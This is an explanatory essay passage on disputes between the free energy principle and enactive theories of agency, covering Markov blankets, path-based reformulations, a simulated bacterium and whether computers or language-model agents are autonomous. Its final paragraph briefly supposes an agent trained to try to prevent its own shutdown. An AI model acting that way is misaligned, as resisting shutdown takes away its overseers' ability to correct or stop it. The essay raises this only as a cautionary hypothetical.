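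The critics also consider a chain of temporary steady states, with no fixed pattern in the changes between them. This would leave more room for the organism's history, but it doesn't explain what triggers a change or what guides the organism during one. Free energy might not fall during a change, in which case the principle would not explain what the organism does when adaptation matters most.

Kiverstein and colleagues respond that an agent choosing actions by expected free energy needs metastable dynamics, in which the parts of a system tend both to act together and to act independently, so the system never settles into one pattern. The agent has to explore as well as exploit what it knows. Exploration can raise free energy for a while, but it lets the agent reorganize itself, and what the agent does next then depends on its history.

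A metastable system can keep returning to familiar states, on average, without getting stuck in any of them. But it can do this under fixed laws and with a fixed set of variables, whereas the critics defined historicity as change in the laws and variables themselves. Kiverstein and colleagues also say that agents change as they learn, which comes closer to what the critics want, but they leave open whether the free energy principle can model metastable systems.

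### Replacing states with paths

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer wrote that the situation might change if a version of the principle could do without the steady state. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) present such a version in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* and describe it as a return to the principle's earlier foundations. *On Bayesian mechanics* also sets out a version based on paths, with no steady state.

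This version assigns probabilities to paths, meaning whole sequences of states over a period, instead of to single states. The system moves according to

ẋ(τ) = f(x) + ω(τ), for 0 ≤ τ ≤ T.

Here x is the state of the system, τ is time, f is the law of motion and ω is a random disturbance. The most probable path is the one the system would follow if every disturbance were zero. The further disturbances push the system off that path, the greater the surprise.

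Suppose a caterpillar gains 20 milligrams a day on average, with independent, normally distributed disturbances that have a standard deviation of 10 milligrams. Gains of 20, 20 and 20 over three days have the lowest possible surprise. Gains of 20, 50 and 20 include a disturbance of three standard deviations, which adds 3²/2 = 4.5 to the surprise. (Friston and colleagues use disturbances that vary smoothly over time, but larger ones also add more surprise.) The caterpillar's weight has no steady state because it keeps growing, but its path has a definite surprise.

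This removes the incompatibility as the critics stated it. But the model still fixes its variables and laws in advance. The state x has a set number of dimensions, and Friston and colleagues assume that the law f "does not change over some relevant time interval". They allow for slow changes in the law by studying periods short enough for it to stay roughly constant. In their example, an organism makes inferences quickly and learns slowly. For nonlinear laws, their way of representing paths is accurate only over short times.

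A model of a caterpillar's growth has no variable for wing angle. Someone who knows about butterflies could include one from the start and leave it unused until metamorphosis, but nobody could include variables in advance for every skill a person might acquire. A modeller can add variables later, but the equations don't explain where the new variables came from.

So a narrower form of the objection remains, and its strength depends on how often living things change their own laws. If they do so rarely or slowly, the path-based version could describe the periods in between. The critics follow the theorists Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, who hold that organisms reorganize themselves almost continually. They point out that a large organism undergoes millions of cell divisions each day, and that these don't produce identical cells. If they are right, the law may never stay constant enough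 for the path-based version to apply.

Reformulating the theory in terms of paths doesn't affect the objection about self-production. Friston and colleagues still begin by dividing the system into internal, blanket and external states. The blanket now makes internal paths independent of external ones, but they still assume the blanket.

### What are the models for?

Several replies depend on what a free energy model is supposed to be. Kiverstein and colleagues accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy", expecting a real organism to have all the properties of the model. In their view, the Markov blanket is a deliberate distortion, like other idealizations in science. An organism can violate the model's assumptions for a time and still conform to them on average.

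The critics had already objected to treating the steady state in this way. Assuming that the Earth is flat works well enough over short distances, but we cannot use a theory that starts from this assumption to work out where it fails. Similarly, they argue, we need some other theory to determine when organisms are close enough to a steady state for the free energy principle to apply. This undermines the claim that the principle is universal, though it does not make the models useless.

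The appeal to idealization also conflicts with the earlier claim by Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and colleagues that any system with a blanket embodies "autopoietic self-generation". If the blanket is a useful distortion in a scientist's model, then having one cannot be what makes a cell self-producing.

In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston defend the principle against the charge of reification. In their view, the principle maps the parts of the world that act like maps. The scientist's map is a model of the whole system, including its environment. Within that model, some states carry statistics about others, which we can interpret as inference, so the scientist's map is distinct from the organism's "map".

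This answers the charge of confusion well, but it applies very widely. Ramstead and colleagues say that most things behave like maps in this sense at some level of description. They also say that the boundary is symmetrical, so the environment is also an agent that models the organism. Enactive theorists want to know why the organism is an agent and its surroundings are not, and a symmetrical boundary cannot explain that difference.

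Ramstead and colleagues also argue that free energy models are the best possible, given what the modeller knows. Their argument relies on a mathematical equivalence with the principle of maximum entropy, which says to choose the probabilities that assume least beyond the known facts. For example, if all we know about a six-sided die is that its average roll is 3.5, we should give each face a probability of 1/6. But we can't learn from the principle that the die has six faces. In the same way, a modeller can use it to find the best probabilities for a given set of variables, but has to supply the variables.

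Ramstead and colleagues accept much of this. They write that specifying the model is often difficult and provides most of the explanation in particular cases. They also say that nobody can falsify the principle, any more than calculus, and that only specific models can be wrong. On this view, answering whether a cell produces itself requires a specific model of the cell.

Kathryn Nave, a University of Edinburgh researcher who wrote a book on the principle, doubts that blankets can help with that question. Kiverstein and colleagues report her argument that organisms are inherently unstable and last only through constant activity, replacing nearly all their material as they do so. A modeller must already know how the organism is organized to decide where the blanket goes. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that her description matches the enactive idea of autonomy, which they hope to model with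 nested blankets. But their proposal does not answer her objection, because it starts with processes that have already been identified.

Nave also thinks the principle leaves its defenders with an unattractive choice between treating agency as merely a convenient way of describing things and attributing it to almost everything. She blames this on the assumption that organisms are like machines, which in her view removes the difference between living and non-living things before the mathematics begins. She doesn't conclude that the two are the same in kind.

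## What does the dispute imply for building artificial agents?

The disagreement about what makes something an agent also affects what engineers would have to build. Kiverstein and colleagues' 2022 paper is about what they call the problem of meaning, which is how to make an artificial agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. A chess program is built to win, but winning matters only to the people who use it, because the program itself is no better or worse off either way.

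Kiverstein and colleagues treat this as the problem of relevance, which has troubled AI research for decades. Suppose a robot has to make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen. Any of the thousands of things it knows might matter, from how kettles work to what a wet floor does to its wheels. It can't check them all, so it needs another way to find the few that do. Organisms seem to manage without such a search. Kiverstein and colleagues think this is because an organism perceives its surroundings in terms of its needs from the start, and they hope a machine with needs of its own would do the same. In 2022 they considered the problem unsolved.

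Machines might become very good at judging what is relevant and still have no needs or values of their own. A good secretary, for example, can tell which of an employer's letters are urgent without having any stake in them.

### Habits in place of a metabolism

In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed two principles for designing artificial agents, which Kiverstein and colleagues, including Froese, use as their starting point. The first is autonomy in the enactive sense. Designers should create conditions in which the agent produces and sustains itself, and would fall apart if it stopped, rather than build its identity directly. The second is adaptivity, which means that the agent steers away from situations that would destroy it.

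Autonomy has proved hard to engineer, because a machine would need something like a metabolism. In 2003, Di Paolo suggested building robots that acquire habits instead. Smoking, for example, strengthens the cravings and routines that lead to more smoking, and if the smoker stops for long enough, the habit can die out. So a habit can be operationally closed and precarious, although its parts include patterns of activity as well as bodily processes. Kiverstein and colleagues call this sensorimotor autonomy. An agent with it would find situations good or bad depending on whether they helped sustain its habits.

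Smoking also harms the smoker, which suggests a drawback for building useful machines. A robot of this kind would get its norms from whichever habits happened to sustain themselves, and those habits might be good for neither the robot nor its owners.

### A simulated bacterium

The main example in the 2022 paper is a simulation from *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020). A simulated bacterium has to find the source of a chemical. At each step it senses only whether the chemical gradient ahead is positive or negative. It can then run one unit forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. It does best to run when the gradient is positive and tumble when it is negative, but at first it doesn't know what either action does. Tschantz and colleagues gave it a prior belief that positive gradients are more probable, which serves as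 its goal.

They compared four ways of choosing actions during learning:

- goal-driven agents chose the action most likely to lead to a positive gradient;
- curious agents chose the action that would teach them most;
- random agents chose by chance;
- active inference agents minimized expected free energy, which combines the goal with curiosity.

Tschantz and colleagues trained 300 agents for each method and length of training. They then placed each agent 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps without further learning. During this test, every agent chose its actions by expected free energy, so any differences came from what the agents had learned.

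The active inference agents needed the least training to finish close to the source. After 4,000 learning steps, 36% of the goal-driven agents still couldn't get more than 50 units closer to it, while all the agents of other types could. Training for 10,000 steps didn't help them. The task was easy, since even random agents learned enough to succeed, and the main advantage of active inference over curiosity or chance was faster learning.

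One of the failed agents tumbled all the time. It believed running was less likely than tumbling to keep the gradient positive, and because it never ran, it never corrected this belief. When Tschantz and colleagues gave an active inference agent the same kind of mistaken belief, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had less to learn from tumbling than from running. It then ran, learned that running usually kept the gradient positive, and kept running.

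Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that the active inference agent "exhibits adaptivity" because it adjusts its behaviour according to how well it is doing. The simulation does show that expected free energy can balance exploring with pursuing a goal. But Di Paolo defined adaptivity in relation to the limits of a system's viability, and the simulated bacterium has no such limits, since it doesn't need food and cannot die.

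Tschantz and colleagues also gave some agents the opposite prior, a preference for negative gradients, and these agents learned mostly about running *down* the gradient. A real bacterium that swam away from its food would starve, but the reversed agents were no worse off than the originals, because the programmers had chosen the preference and nothing about the agent depended on it.

The simulation also falls short of sensorimotor autonomy, since the agent's knowledge doesn't fade when it stops acting on it. The agent that always tumbled came closest to a self-sustaining habit, because its tumbling preserved the belief that made it tumble, but active inference broke that pattern.

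Real bacteria also differ from the simulated one in that they don't plan. According to *Born to act*, a 2025 paper on desire and deferred action, signals pass directly from a bacterium's receptors to its molecular motor, so it cannot put off an action. The simulated bacterium compares the expected results of its actions, though it lacks a real bacterium's metabolism. If bacteria are sense-making agents, as enactive theorists hold, then planning isn't necessary for agency.

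Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that a model of autonomy may not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. Their example exists only inside a computer and does not produce itself by exchanging matter or energy with its surroundings. They also report Froese and Taguchi's 2019 argument that a simulated agent, unlike an organism, does not depend on its own activity to continue existing.

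Froese and Taguchi add that meaning can't affect what an agent does in a fully deterministic simulation, so an agent needs some indeterminacy. This part of the argument is weaker, because adding chance events would make an agent's behaviour harder to predict without making it depend on what things mean to the agent.

### Does the free energy principle require symmetry?

Enactive theorists also require an agent to have "interactional asymmetry", meaning that it regulates how it and its environment affect each other. For example, the wind moves both a leaf and a bird, but the bird can fold its wings to change how much the wind moves it.

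Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, argued that the principle's assumptions leave little room for asymmetry. They studied linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of the variables, plus noise, and concentrated on those whose variables influence one another only weakly. These are among the simplest systems to which the principle could apply, and Aguilera and colleagues thought more complicated ones were unlikely to do better.

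They first checked whether such systems have Markov blankets. A blanket can fail even if internal and external states never influence each other directly. Suppose one blanket variable drives both an internal and an external variable. Both then depend on the blanket's earlier values, so even if we know its present value, we can still learn something about the external variable from the internal one.

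For example, suppose an internal variable, an external variable and the blanket between them each decay at a rate of 1, with independent noise of equal strength. If the blanket drives the other two with a strength of 0.5, their correlation given the blanket is about 0.06. If they also drive the blanket with a strength of 0.5, that correlation is exactly zero.

Aguilera and colleagues then examined the circulating motion, the term with Q in Friston's equation. To connect a system's motion with free energy, Friston had assumed in 2019 that there is no circulation between the internal, active, sensory and external states. Aguilera and colleagues tested when this is true. When influences are weak, the circulation is approximately

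Q = (σ²/2)(C − Cᵀ).

Here σ² is the strength of the noise, C lists how strongly each variable influences every other, and Cᵀ lists the same influences with their directions reversed. The circulation between two variables is therefore zero only if they influence each other equally.

In Friston's scheme, external states do not directly influence active states. For the two to influence each other equally, active states must not directly influence external states either. By the same reasoning, sensory states must not directly influence internal ones. This leaves a chain of external, sensory, active and internal states, in that order, where neighbours influence each other equally. Oddly, such an agent could act on the world only through its own sensory states.

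However, enactive theorists have a somewhat different asymmetry in mind, in which an agent changes how strongly it and the world influence each other. Aguilera and colleagues compare the strengths of influences in linear systems, where those strengths are fixed, so by the enactive standard none of these systems is an agent, whether symmetrical or not.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied that blankets may still be common in large systems. They agree that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and they work out what else it takes. In their simplest case, internal and external states are independent given the blanket if

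Q_ηs H_sμ = 0.

The first factor describes circulation between external and sensory states, and the second describes statistical dependence between sensory and internal states. If interactions are local, most entries in both are zero, and the non-zero entries rarely fall in the same positions. If two lists of 20 numbers each have five non-zero entries in random positions, the chance that none of these positions match is about 19%. For lists of 1,000 numbers, still with five non-zero entries each, it is about 98%. But a strict blanket requires the product to be zero for every pair of internal and external variables, and larger systems have more pairs.

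Heins and Da Costa don't discuss agency, but their equations imply that the loop doesn't have to be fully symmetrical. Even when there is a blanket, active states can influence external states that don't directly influence them in return. In the linear case, though, the rest of the system determines how strong this one-way influence must be, so an agent would satisfy the condition only by careful design or coincidence.

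In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López, Heins and colleagues (2022) then looked for Markov blankets in two nonlinear systems with six variables each. Earlier work had found a blanket in the first, a pair of linked chaotic systems, by using a Gaussian approximation. Without the approximation, ten million simulated runs showed no blanket. The second, a network of two-state units, had a blanket when its units influenced each other equally. But the further it was from equilibrium, the more its internal and external states depended on each other given the blanket. That trend is unfavourable for a theory of living things, which are far from equilibrium. It is not known whether larger systems avoid it.

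Defenders of the principle have two other replies. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts most of the 2021 derivations he discusses but conjectures that the path-based version of the principle avoids the problem. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that an agent could regulate its interactions during periods when its blanket temporarily fails. But the 2021 result concerns how strongly the parts influence one another, and such a failure need not change that.

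Engineers can still build active inference agents. Tschantz and colleagues wrote expected free energy into their program as a rule for choosing actions, and the rule works whether or not the program has the steady state and Markov blanket that Friston's physics requires. The 2021 result casts doubt on a different claim, that any machine that persists can already be described as minimizing free energy.

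### Can a computer be autonomous?

Enactive theorists have usually denied that computers are autonomous, because a computer receives instructions and turns inputs into outputs. In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue that a computer can be autonomous. Their example is a physical Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules.

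If a thermostat's sensor is in one house and its radiator is in another, the sensor provides an input and the radiator an output. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air that the sensor measures, so the process forms a loop with no natural beginning or end. A Turing machine that reads from one tape and writes to another resembles the first arrangement. An ordinary Turing machine reads from and writes to the same tape, so it also forms a loop.

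In *enactivism computation and autonomy*, a blog post about the same argument, Dewhurst adds that a program counts as instructions only for a machine with the right structure. In that sense, the machine's own structure determines what it does. On precariousness, he says we can easily imagine a computer that finds its own energy and maintains its own parts.

The loop in these examples is weaker than the closure that Di Paolo and Thompson require, because its parts don't sustain one another. Removing the tape from a Turing machine, for example, leaves the rest of the machine intact. The argument therefore depends on the imagined computer that maintains itself. Such a machine might well be autonomous, but its autonomy would come from maintaining itself rather than from computing.

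Villalobos and Dewhurst do establish the more limited claim that computing doesn't rule out autonomy. They also accept that, for enactive theorists, autonomy alone may not be enough for cognition.

### Present-day AI agents

The positions in this dispute set different requirements for a machine. Friston's general argument requires a Markov blanket. Kirchhoff and colleagues also require planning by expected free energy for adaptive active inference. Enactive theorists require precarious closure and adaptivity.

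| System | Markov blanket | Planning by expected free energy | Precarious closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled pendulums | Yes, according to Kirchhoff and colleagues | No | No |
| Simulated bacterium | Assumed | Yes | No |
| Living bacterium | Disputed | No, if it cannot defer action | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Yes, on Ramstead's broad reading | Not usually | No |

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code. Since 2022, these agents have become far better at picking out what is relevant. They can complete long software projects without being told in advance which files or errors will matter. This is evidence against the idea that a machine must have needs of its own to cope with open-ended situations.

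But this skill doesn't give an agent norms of its own. When an agent repairs a program, its goal comes from its training or its user, and its existence doesn't depend on whether the repair works. If the agent stops working altogether, its language model stays in storage unchanged. People supply the electricity and replace broken hardware. Some agents save notes and read them later, which creates a loop like the one through the Turing machine's tape, but the notes don't decay when the agent stops using them.

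Trying to prevent its own shutdown would not be enough for an agent to meet the enactive standard. Training could give it that aim, just as Tschantz and colleagues gave their bacteria a preference for one gradient or the other. The aim could still have serious effects, since an agent can pursue a goal skilfully whether or not the goal is its own in the enactive sense.
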